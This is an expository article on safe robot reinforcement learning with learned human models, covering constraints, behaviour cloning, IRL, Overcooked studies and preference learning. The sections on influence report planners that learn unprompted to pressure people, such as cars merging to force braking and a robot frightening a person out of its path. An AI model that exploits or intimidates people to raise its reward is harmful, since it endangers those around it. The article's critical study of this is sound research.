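# Learned human models as a second decision process in safe robot reinforcement learning

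## The robot's task process and the second process that models a person

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. Roboticists use it to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and fly. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm, which are harder to write when people share the room with the robot. A person moves when she likes, has wishes that no sensor measures, expects certain things of the robot, and may reach for the stop button. So a robot can carry a learned model of her alongside the description of its own task. Engineers can use this human model in the robot's predictions, objective or constraints, and that choice determines what goes wrong when the model is inaccurate.

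Suppose a kitchen robot has to deliver a cup. The reward its designers wrote gives 10 for a short route that passes close to a person standing at the counter, and 7 for a long route that keeps well away from her. That reward has no term for the person.

### The task process

The standard description of such a job is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice under uncertainty with five parts, $M = \langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, which in the kitchen record where the robot, the cup and the person are. $A$ is the set of actions the robot can take. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only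 on the present state and action. This assumption is mild for cups and counters but stronger for people, because someone the robot startled ten minutes ago may react differently now, and a state that holds only positions doesn't record that.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the robot's rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value of a policy is its expected return,

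$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

an average over all the ways a run could go. The kitchen's 10 and 7 are returns in this sense.

A real robot has far too many states for anyone to list the best action in each. In policy search, engineers instead fix a family of policies $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is a list of adjustable numbers such as the weights of a neural network, and look for the $\theta$ with the highest expected return. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes an algorithm that creates pairs of candidates by adding random noise to the parameters for one and subtracting the same noise for the other. It scores every candidate on total reward and constraint violations in the scenarios where the current policy does worst, then shifts the parameters towards the better candidate in each pair. The policy must pass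 a statistical check before it counts as safe. Other methods estimate a gradient and follow it. Both approaches raise the value of the objective, whether or not it measures anything a person cares about.

### What "safe" means

Designers could discourage harm by subtracting it from the reward, but then a large enough reward pays for any amount of harm. A constrained MDP, or CMDP, keeps the two apart. It adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_k$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_k$, and the search may only choose among policies that respect every limit:

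$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

$J_{C_i}$ is computed like the return, with the cost in place of the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the safety condition, which are not interchangeable.

The most popular one is the limit on expected cost shown above. Because it constrains an average, it treats a robot that incurs a cost of 1 on every run the same as one that incurs a cost of 100 on one run in a hundred. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this definition and states explicitly that it does not guarantee a cost below the limit on each run.

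A limit on the probability of harm, which the literature calls a chance constraint, asks for something different: the robot must get through the whole run without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The two are related by a simple inequality, which Wachi and colleagues use to compare formulations:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some state in the run is unsafe}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps in the run}].$$

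Suppose a robot arm leans on somebody in one run out of a hundred and stays there for fifty time steps. The probability of harm is 0.01, while the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. A designer who caps the expected count at 0.01 therefore gets the probability guarantee as well, but also rules out policies that the probability limit would have allowed. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two conditions as related but not equivalent. They coincide if the cost is 1 at the moment of harm and cannot recur in the same run, because the expected total cost is then the probability of harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this to turn a chance constraint into an ordinary CMDP. For planetary exploration and medical treatment, researchers have used stricter conditions that must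 hold at every time step with probability 1.

The timing of the safety constraint also matters, because policy search produces many policies before the final one, and a robot learning on real hardware executes many of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires every policy chosen for execution to keep its expected cost under the limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this by having the robot switch to a conservative policy whenever pessimistic predictions from its learned dynamics indicate that it should. Mestres and colleagues restrict each update of the parameters. Their algorithm considers only steps that keep the estimated constraint in check, and takes the one closest to the step that would improve the task most. They prove that, with high probability, the violation during training stays below a margin equal to the bias in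 the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of trial runs grows. If the starting policy is unsafe, the violation decays towards that margin. The probability that the guarantee holds falls with each further update. They also trained policies this way for a humanoid and a small drone, and acknowledge that some of the theorem's assumptions fail in that implementation.

All of these guarantees apply to a cost function someone has already written. If it leaves out something the person at the counter objects to, the robot can stay within every limit and still treat her badly.

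### Why robotics came to need a model of people

*A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that learn safe regions of the state space, formally verify actions or use guarantees from control theory, and observes that most of them do not consider interaction between humans and robots. To address this gap, it proposes a framework that is a three-stage agenda rather than an algorithm.

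The first stage is safe exploration, in which a robot in a new environment has to find out how things work without hurting anyone. Trial and error is badly suited to this because a robot without a model of the world cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. A human overseer can step in, as parents do with infants, but Gu and colleagues judge that this takes too much labour for complex real-world tasks, which is a practical reason to learn a model of the overseer.

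Safety value alignment is needed because sensors can detect only some harms directly, such as a collision between vehicles or a broken arm. A person has to judge, for example, whether an autonomous car ought to cut into a queue to raise its reward, and the robot has to infer that judgement from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections.

The last stage is safe collaboration, in which robot and person share a goal and often an object. Gu and colleagues point out that most earlier human-centred work ignored how people and robots influence each other during collaboration. For example, a robot slows down for a pedestrian, who then steps aside because it slowed down. They also fault one packaging robot's evaluation for not testing the learned policy on people outside the training set.

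The stages are probably less separate in practice. A robot that learns in an occupied kitchen explores around people from the start, so it needs some model of them well before anyone has aligned its values. Gu and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want people involved at every stage. Their list still shows that "a model of the human" covers several different jobs.

### A second process for the person

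The human model can have the same form as the task process, $M_H = \langle S_H, A_H, T_H, R_H, \gamma_H \rangle$, where $S_H$ contains the states as the person sees them, $A_H$ the actions she considers, $T_H$ her beliefs about what those actions lead to, and $R_H$ her own reward. $T_H$ is especially important because it is a belief and can be false. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites the finding that people tend to neglect inertia when judging how objects move. A person who steers a robot badly may therefore be acting sensibly given what she believes about how it moves.

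*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives the cleanest formal version. It represents the robot's true model and the person's understanding of the robot as two MDPs that share states and actions but differ in dynamics, reward and discount factor. The actions in the person's process are the robot's actions as she imagines them, whereas a model of what she will do next would use her own actions. Different dynamics make this problem harder than adding another reward or cost to the same MDP. One standard method for solving a CMDP uses how often a policy visits each state-action pair, which depends on the transition function and the discount factor. Two sets of dynamics produce two sets of frequencies, so that method no longer works.

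"Auxiliary decision process" is a convenient description of $M_H$, not an established term. In the CMDP literature, "auxiliary" usually describes the cost functions. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025), which presents a method for meeting people's expectations within safety limits, uses the closest wording for the two processes together, "two separate decision models".

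Few systems learn all of $M_H$. Reddy and colleagues learn only the person's beliefs about dynamics, using several tasks with known rewards. They need more than one task because, with only one, the algorithm can explain any behavior with a model in which she believes every action leads straight to the goal. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, consider learning both the person's dynamics and her reward from feedback, and call it possible but impractical. They instead learn a single surrogate reward that scores how expected each step looks to her. Other systems fit her policy directly, without inferring the reward behind it.

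Designers must either assume what a system does not learn or do without it. To infer a person's reward from her behaviour, they need a rule that links the two, such as Boltzmann rationality, under which she is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. They usually also assume that her beliefs about the robot are correct. Gong and Zhang (2020) warn in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that when those beliefs are biased, the estimate of what she wants can be wrong too.

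### Four kinds of human model

*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) distinguishes the robot's model of the person's goals and capabilities from the person's model of the robot's goals and capabilities. A robot needs an estimate of each to act well around people. Models of a person's behaviour and preferences concern her own goals and capabilities, while models of her expectations concern her model of the robot. Models of her interventions draw on both.

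A behaviour model predicts what the person will do. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two ways to build one. The robot can treat her as a black box and fit a function from situations to actions, as it might for any moving part of its environment. Or it can use what psychologists call a theory of mind, which here means assuming that she is pursuing some reward, inferring that reward from her actions (inverse reinforcement learning), and predicting that she will keep pursuing it. In the kitchen, a behaviour model estimates whether she will step back from the counter as the robot passes.

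Preference models represent what a person wants, which her movements may not reveal. The cup's recipient might prefer the long route even though she would have stepped back for the short one. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) show people pairs of short clips from a learned simulator of a driving game and ask which clip they prefer and whether safety was the reason. They then train a reward model on the answers.

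Her expectations of the robot are also separate from her preferences. She may expect it to take the short route because every previous delivery came that way, and still dislike that route. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) describes a model that sorts driving interactions into a few recognisable patterns, such as driving straight or merging, and uses the pattern to estimate how a human onlooker expects the robot to move.

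An intervention model predicts when a person would stop the robot or take over. According to *MILE* (2025), she has to decide before she sees the robot's next action, so her decision depends on what she expects the robot to do. In the model, she intervenes only if her own choice seems considerably better than the action she expects, and the required margin depends on how much effort intervening takes. So if stopping the robot takes a lot of effort, the fact that she doesn't intervene is weak evidence that she approves.

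### Three places where the model can enter

When the human model goes into the predictions, it becomes part of the robot's transition function. The robot's next state depends on what she does, so the planner averages over her likely actions:

$$\hat T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_H} \hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, a, a_H),$$

where $\hat\pi_H$ is her estimated policy and $P$ is the physics of the room, given both actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) sets up the problem in this way, with a person who sees the robot's action before choosing her own. It also lets her choice depend on the entire history of the interaction, which deals with the person whom the robot startled ten minutes ago.

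The human model supplies the objective with a learned score $u$, which the search tries to increase. Gong and Zhang weight this score and add it to the designers' reward, roughly $J_R(\pi) + \lambda J_u(\pi)$, along with terms that reward variety. Kazantzidis and colleagues have no designers' reward, so the learned score is their whole objective.

When the human model is used in the constraints, it supplies a cost $C_H$, and the policy search must keep $J_{C_H}(\pi) \le d_H$. This cost could be the predicted probability that the person would hit the stop button, or a learned measure of her discomfort. The kind of model does not determine where it is used, because a designer can turn the same preference data into either a reward to increase or a cost to limit.

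If the model of the person at the counter is wrong, the effect depends on how the robot uses the model. If the model predicts her movements and she does not step back as forecast, the error affects both the expected return and the expected cost, because the planner computes them with the same transition function. The short route can then satisfy every limit in the planner's calculations and still break one in the kitchen. If the model supplies a score in the objective, an error leaves correctly written limits intact, but the robot pursues the wrong goal within them. If the model supplies a constraint, an error makes the set of permitted policies wrong. That set may include a route that frightens her, or it may exclude both routes, in which case she does not get her cup.

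## Predicting what people will do and planning around it

To plan a route past the person at the counter, the robot needs a probability for each thing she might do next. A behaviour model $\hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$ gives the probability that she takes action $a_H$ in state $s$. Engineers train the model on recordings of people and build it into the robot's transition function. The policy search then treats her behaviour as part of the environment.

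### Learning the model from recordings

The most direct method is behaviour cloning. Researchers record people doing a task and cut the recordings into pairs, each made up of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took in it. They then adjust the parameters $\phi$ of a model until the recorded actions come out as probable as possible:

$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi \Big( -\sum_i \log \hat\pi_\phi(a_i \mid s_i) \Big).$$

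Programs that label photographs learn in the same way, with labels in place of actions.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) cloned players of a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. For each of five kitchen layouts, they collected about 16 games between pairs of people. With so little data, they described each state to the model using 64 hand-chosen features, such as the relative positions of the other cook and the nearest onion. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that makes a clone act at random after three time steps in the same place. Cloning teaches a model what people do in the situations they got into. One wrong prediction can put the clone in a situation that no recording covers,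 where its output is little better than a guess.

The other method predicts from a reward fitted by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Under the Boltzmann rule the prediction is

$$\hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \hat Q_H(s, a_H)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, \hat Q_H(s, a')\big)},$$

where $\hat Q_H(s, a_H)$ is the estimated value, to her, of taking action $a_H$ and continuing from there. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, fitted a driver's reward to five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to other cars. The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes.

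A fitted reward can be used on a road that nobody drove in the recordings, because the model recalculates which actions have high reward there. But the designer has to assume that the listed features cover what drivers care about, and that drivers pursue it about as reliably as $\beta$ implies. Carroll and colleagues suggest building this kind of structure into cloned models to help them generalize beyond their training data.

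### The person as part of the transition function

Let $T(s' \mid s, a_R, a_H)$ be the joint transition function, which takes in both the robot's action $a_R$ and hers. If the two act at the same moment, the planner's average over her likely actions is

$$\hat T(s' \mid s, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_R, a_H).$$

The left-hand side no longer contains her action, so the result is an ordinary MDP with one decision-maker. Any policy search method will run on it.

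Programmers usually run the behaviour model inside a simulator instead of computing the sum. At each time step, the model draws an action for the person, the simulator moves both parties, and the search algorithm receives only the new state. Over many steps, the draws reproduce the average. Carroll and colleagues trained their agents this way and unexpectedly found that, in most layouts, an agent that started out beside a competent cloned cook never learned to play well, because the clone earned the points without it. They therefore trained each agent with a copy of itself first and brought in the clone gradually.

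In the kitchen, suppose the short route earns its return of 10 only if the person steps back. If she stays where she is, the robot has to stop and earns nothing, and it has a 0.1 probability of touching her first. The designers allow a contact probability of at most 0.02. If the model predicts a 0.9 probability that she steps back, the short route appears to have an expected return of 9 and a contact probability of 0.01, so the robot prefers it to the long route, which returns 7. If the true probability is 0.6, the short route has an expected return of only 6 and a contact probability of 0.04, so the robot has chosen the worse route and broken its safety limit. Over a longer run, such errors can accumulate.

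The formula also applies the Markov assumption to her behaviour. Someone who gets used to the robot violates this assumption, and the players in the Overcooked experiment violated it too.

### What the model was worth with real people

Carroll and colleagues asked whether an agent needs a model of people at all. By 2019, programs trained only against copies of themselves had beaten experts at Go and other competitive games. The researchers argued that this success depends on the games being competitive. A program that plans for a perfect opponent can only gain when the opponent makes a mistake; in their example, it gets 7 points instead of the 3 it planned for. When the two sides share a score, planning for perfect play can lead to a poor result. In the cooperative example, the program tries for 8 points, which requires its partner to choose the matching branch. The partner chooses the other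 branch, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

In their version of Overcooked, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and carry the soup to a counter for 20 points. The researchers trained one kind of agent by self-play, with a copy of itself as partner, another in a small population of agents, and a third with a model cloned from recordings of human play. They then tested all three in simulation with a second clone, made from the half of the recordings they had held back. The first two kinds scored very well with partners like those they had trained with, but far worse with the second clone. The third kind did much better with it, though still not as well as an agent trained with that same clone.

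Carroll and colleagues also tested the agents with 60 people recruited online. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent, for 400 time steps per game. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than both of the others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all layouts, the kind of agent significantly affected the score ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$), and the clone-trained agent outscored both the self-play agent ($p = .01$) and the population-trained agent ($p < .01$). The advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers guess that this is because people can adapt to an awkward agent, while a clone cannot. For example, the self-play agents kept to one direction around a ring-shaped kitchen and repeatedly bumped into their partners until the partners gave way.

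These results exclude 41 games that were broken off or in which the user mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When the uncooperative games are included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance ($p = .06$). Excluding them is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but a robot in a public place will meet people who test it on purpose, and a model trained only on cooperative players has no data on such people.

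The benefit also depended on the quality of the model. In the two layouts where the clones played poorly, the agents trained with them were less successful. A planner that searched ahead using one clone and then played with the other often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a cloned model's errors, and suggest periodically collecting new data with the current agent and retraining the clone on it.

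### Training for a range of partners

The clone may have helped only because it behaved erratically. It took its partner into a wider variety of states than another well-trained agent would have, and that practice might be useful whether or not the clone resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because the population-trained agents should have had the same benefit and still did poorly, but they could not rule it out. The test was weak because the population had only three agents, and much of the later work in Overcooked has trained agents with a wider range of partners.

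*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent trained with partners that follow many different conventions, or settled ways of dividing the work. Twenty-five people played with CoMeDi and three other agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi's average score exceeded the 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$). Of 5,000 observations from its games with users, 2,349 matched one specific convention with a probability above one half. No single convention explained what people did in the rest, so training with many conventions probably helped more than a good guess at a single human convention would have.

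A behaviour model built from efficient players will mispredict anyone who wants something else, so a broad pool of training partners needs to include different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. Her partner is an agent trained with competent partners that all pursue the game's official score. The agent ignores her tomatoes and adds onions to the pot, which produces a mixed soup worth nothing. The paper's remedy is to add partners with different preferences to the pool, including preferences that lower the score.

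Other researchers let the agent adjust during play. *CooT* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to adapt to a partner based on their interaction so far. In its user study, each participant plays with seven agents in each of three layouts, so participants can compare the agents directly. Researchers also still use clones in place of people. *BCR-DRL* (2024) evaluates its method with the cloned cooks from 2019. Tests with clones are easy to run and repeat, but a clone cannot adapt to its partner, and people's adaptation narrowed the gap between agents when Carroll and colleagues tested with real users.

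### Checking a strategy against the model

Cooks who collide in Overcooked only block each other, so a high score is evidence of smooth teamwork but provides little evidence about the risk of injury. For a safety limit, an engineer wants the probability that a given strategy ends in a crash. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, compute this with a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a complete description of a system with random behaviour, rather than estimating it from trial runs as a simulation would.

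Their human model describes a person walking along a pavement who tries to follow the path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. For each aim, a table lists the value of going left, straight on or right, given the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. The model combines the three aims' values for each direction using weights, which IRL can supply, and turns the results into probabilities with a Boltzmann-type formula. Once the researchers specify where the obstacles, litter and path markers are, a program can write out the walker's behaviour as an MDP.

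On a grid, two obstacles are often equally near. The tables then give two different sets of probabilities and no reason to prefer either. Junges and colleagues leave the choice open and treat it as the move of an opponent. Adding the robot produces a two-player game, and the model checker looks for the robot strategy $\sigma_R$ that does best against the least favourable way $\sigma_E$ of settling the open choices:

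$$\max_{\sigma_R} \min_{\sigma_E}\ \mathbb{P}\big(\text{the robot reaches the far side without a crash}\big).$$

The game preserves this kind of uncertainty, while the averaged formula hides it by requiring a single probability for each action. The resulting guarantee holds for every interpretation of the tables, but it may not hold if the tables are wrong.

The main obstacle is the size of the game. On an 8-by-8 grid with seven objects, it had 16 million states and took 20 hours to build and three to solve. On an 11-by-11 grid, building it took 198 hours. Junges and colleagues cut that time to 19 seconds by letting the robot settle the open choices, which turns the game back into an MDP that faster software can handle. This amounts to assuming that the walker resolves every ambiguity in the robot's favour, so the result is too optimistic to serve as a safety guarantee.

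Model checking revealed flaws in the human model before any robot was involved. When the researchers analysed the walker alone on a larger grid, they found that most simulated walkers needed more than 30 steps to get across, and concluded that the model makes people walk in wavy lines. The tables reward reaching a path marker and contain no penalty for going in circles. In many cases, simulated walkers also had a substantial chance of leaving the grid, because the tables do not account for its border. These flaws would make the model a poor basis for a robot's planning. The researchers also had no data on how people avoid a moving obstacle, so they assumed that the walker would either ignore the robot or avoid it as she would a fixed obstacle.

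### Learning about the person while interacting with her

Recordings of people with other people, or of people alone, don't show how they behave around the robot. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, collect the data during the interaction itself. Their algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop fits a reward for the person, with parameters $\theta_H$, to what she did while the robot was following its current policy. The outer loop then changes the robot's policy, through parameters $\theta_R$, to raise the robot's own return:

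$$\min_{\theta_R} f\big(\theta_R, \theta_H^*(\theta_R)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_H^*(\theta_R) = \arg\min_{\theta_H} L(\theta_R, \theta_H).$$

Here $f$ is the negative of the robot's expected return, and $L$ measures how badly the fitted reward explains her recorded actions. Since $\theta_H^*$ depends on $\theta_R$, the fitted reward changes as the robot does. Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of $f$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. This means the process converges, but it doesn't limit the number of collisions along the way.

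One of their experiments simulates a crosswalk where a robot and a pedestrian cross paths on the way to separate goals, and both lose points if they come too close. The robot ended with an average return of −21.1, against −20.2 for a method given both true rewards from the start. An algorithm based on the assumption that the pedestrian shared the robot's goals reached only −54.2. Another, which fitted the pedestrian's reward to her behaviour around a robot still acting on its initial reward, scored −101.5. Planning from data on how someone behaved around an earlier version of the robot can evidently work worse than planning from a crude assumption.

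The collision rate rose before it fell. At first the robot and the pedestrian both wandered about and seldom met. Collisions became more frequent once both began to head for their goals, and declined only as the learned rewards gave more weight to avoiding them. After about 100 rounds, the rate was close to that of the method with full knowledge. The collision rate midway through learning would be unacceptable with real pedestrians, so a robot that learns this way needs a separate safeguard from the first day. Mao and colleagues calculated collision rates with both parties following policies derived from the learned rewards, so the simulated pedestrian behaved as the model predicts. The final rate therefore doesn't measure how often the robot would hit someone who behaves differently.

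### When the robot's actions change hers

People respond to robots, and a good behaviour model includes the response. If the person sees the robot's move before making her own, the model becomes $\hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_R)$. The robot's action then affects the averaged transition function both through $T$, by physically changing the next state, and through $\hat\pi_H$, by changing what she does. The search algorithm treats both effects the same way, so if moving closer makes her step aside, moving closer becomes a way to clear the path, just as pushing is a way to open a door. With a model that depends only on $s$, the robot can still influence her this way one step later, because its position is part of the state.

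Predictions are more accurate when the model accounts for how people react to the robot. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) found that, in highly interactive situations, a predictor given the robot's future plan made significantly smaller errors about where the person would end up than one without it. A model trained on logged driving can still pick up a coincidence as if it were a reaction. If drivers in the recordings usually merged when the car behind was already slowing, the model may learn that merging makes people slow down, and a robot that relies on that prediction could cut in front of someone who has no intention of braking.

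Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, showed that a planner can use such reactions on real drivers. They start from the complaint that autonomous cars which predict other drivers' paths and keep out of the way are defensive and hard to read. In their model the car commits to a short sequence of controls $u_R$, such as steering and acceleration, and the driver answers with the sequence that is best for her:

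$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the current physical state, $R_H$ is the driver's total reward over the next few moments, learned by IRL, and $R_R$ is the car's total reward over the same period. This is a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game. It assumes the driver can tell what the car will do over that short period. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again.

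To improve a plan, the algorithm needs to know how the car's reward changes with its controls:

$$\frac{d R_R}{d u_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The first term is the direct effect. The second is the effect that runs through the driver, and a planner that regards her as a moving obstacle leaves it out. Her response $u_H^*$ has no formula of its own, but at her best response the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

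$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}.$$

Every quantity on the right comes from the learned human reward. If that reward is wrong, the car misjudges how much influence it has.

Ten licensed drivers tested this in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only ordinary driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the other conditions, the researchers added a term for something the human driver should do, and the planner computed how to bring it about. To slow the driver down, the car merged in front of her, and her squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition ($F(1,160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$). To make her change lanes, it straddled two lanes, leaving only a third lane free, and drivers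 moved left or right as planned ($F(2,227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$). To let her go first at an intersection, it backed up slightly, and significantly more drivers went first ($\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$). Sadigh notes that real drivers responded in the intended direction but did not match the model exactly. The effect was reliable in the simulator, but this experiment doesn't establish that it would be on a road, where a driver has more to lose and may be distracted.

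No one programmed these manoeuvres. The car also merged in front of people when its only objective was to reach its destination quickly, because making someone brake was the fastest way to get there.

### Useful and dangerous influence

Some traffic situations can't be resolved unless one driver influences another. Two cars that each wait for the other at an intersection will stay there, and a car that never expects anyone to make room may never get onto a busy motorway. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found that a car is more efficient when it plans with people's reactions than when it treats them as moving obstacles, though they describe the obstacle approach as physically safe. An overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) calls manoeuvres that influence other drivers safer in many settings. *Maximizing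 Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes that autonomous cars use such manoeuvres to guide human drivers into an arrangement that lets more vehicles through. The paper acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" what the human driver does.

A robot can also influence people in order to learn about them. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) considers a driver stuck behind an autonomous car. If the car just watches, it concludes that she wants to go no faster than it does. If it tests her and finds that she would rather speed up, it can help her into another lane, which in the paper's simulation involves slowing down to block her until she moves over. Sadigh has a general version of the idea. The car keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type of driver $\theta$, such as attentive or distracted,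 and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of her actions. The car's reward includes a bonus for reducing its uncertainty:

$$r = r_R + \lambda\,\big(H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and $\lambda$ determines how much the car will give up for information. A car with this reward edges towards the next lane to see whether the driver there reacts. Sadigh keeps the penalty for collisions in $r_R$ while the car does so. The difficulty is that the distracted driver, whom the test is supposed to identify, is also the one least likely to brake.

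A robot's influence on a person can do harm even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose the person in the kitchen steps back with probability 0.6 when the robot approaches at normal speed, and with probability 0.95 when it approaches fast, because it frightens her. If she doesn't step back, the fast robot touches her with probability 0.3. The fast approach then has an expected return of 9.5 and a contact probability of 0.015, which is under the limit of 0.02. At normal speed, the short route has an expected return of 6 and breaks the limit. The robot therefore takes the fast approach, which is the correct choice by the designers' own measures. The model predicts her behaviour accurately, but neither the reward nor the costs include her fear, and a better prediction model cannot add it. Accurate prediction makes the omission worse, because the robot would have taken the long route if its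 model hadn't predicted that fear would make her step back.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that autonomous cars have started to become more aggressive as their planners exploit the game between the car and human drivers, and it adds courtesy towards the human driver to the car's objective. The paper also finds that courtesy helps to explain how people drive in recorded traffic, so the aggressive planner imitates human drivers poorly. Repeated pressure may change what people want as well as what they do, which matters for any robot that learns their preferences from their behaviour.

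A practical test for whether influence is useful or dangerous is what happens if the person doesn't react. If the car backs up at an intersection and the other driver doesn't respond, both lose a few seconds, but if it merges in front of her and she doesn't brake, they may crash. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence* includes a test of this sort, with a simulated "stubborn" person who never changes her goal and an adversarial one who always heads for wherever the robot seems to be going.

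Designers can build the same question into the planning problem by calculating the return with a human model that reacts to the robot and the cost with one that doesn't. In the kitchen, the probability of contact with a person who never moves is 0.3 for the fast approach and 0.1 for the normal one. Both exceed the limit, so the robot takes the long route for a return of 7. This rule also forbids every manoeuvre that is safe only because people normally cooperate, including many ordinary merges. A robot that monitors how accurately it predicts the person in front of it can relax the rule when its predictions are good.

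## Learning what people want and adding it to the robot's reward

The kitchen robot's reward and costs leave out the fear that its fast approach causes the person at the counter. She probably could not write the missing term, since few people can put a number on how unpleasant a fast robot is, but she can usually say which of two deliveries she prefers. Preference learning turns many such answers into a reward function, which engineers use as the robot's objective or add to its existing one.

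### From a choice between two clips to a reward

A trajectory segment, or clip, is a short run of states and actions. A person watches two clips, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and her answer becomes a label $\mu$: 1 if she prefers the first, 0 if she prefers the second, and 0.5 if she finds them equally good. A neural network $\hat r(s,a)$ gives every step a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard rule for paired comparisons, converts the scores into the probability that she picks the first clip:

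$$p = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer she chose:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu \log p + (1-\mu)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Kazantzidis and colleagues use this formulation, which Paul Christiano and colleagues applied to deep reinforcement learning in 2017.

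Suppose the robot passes well away from the person in the first clip and close to the person in the second. The untrained network gives the first clip a total of 1 and the second a total of 2, so $p = e^1/(e^1+e^2) \approx 0.27$. She prefers the first clip, so $\mu = 1$ and the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two totals is $p - \mu = -0.73$, so training raises the first total relative to the second. If the totals move to 1.8 and 1.2, $p$ rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.44. Because the network scores individual steps, training also changes its scores for similar steps in clips she never saw.

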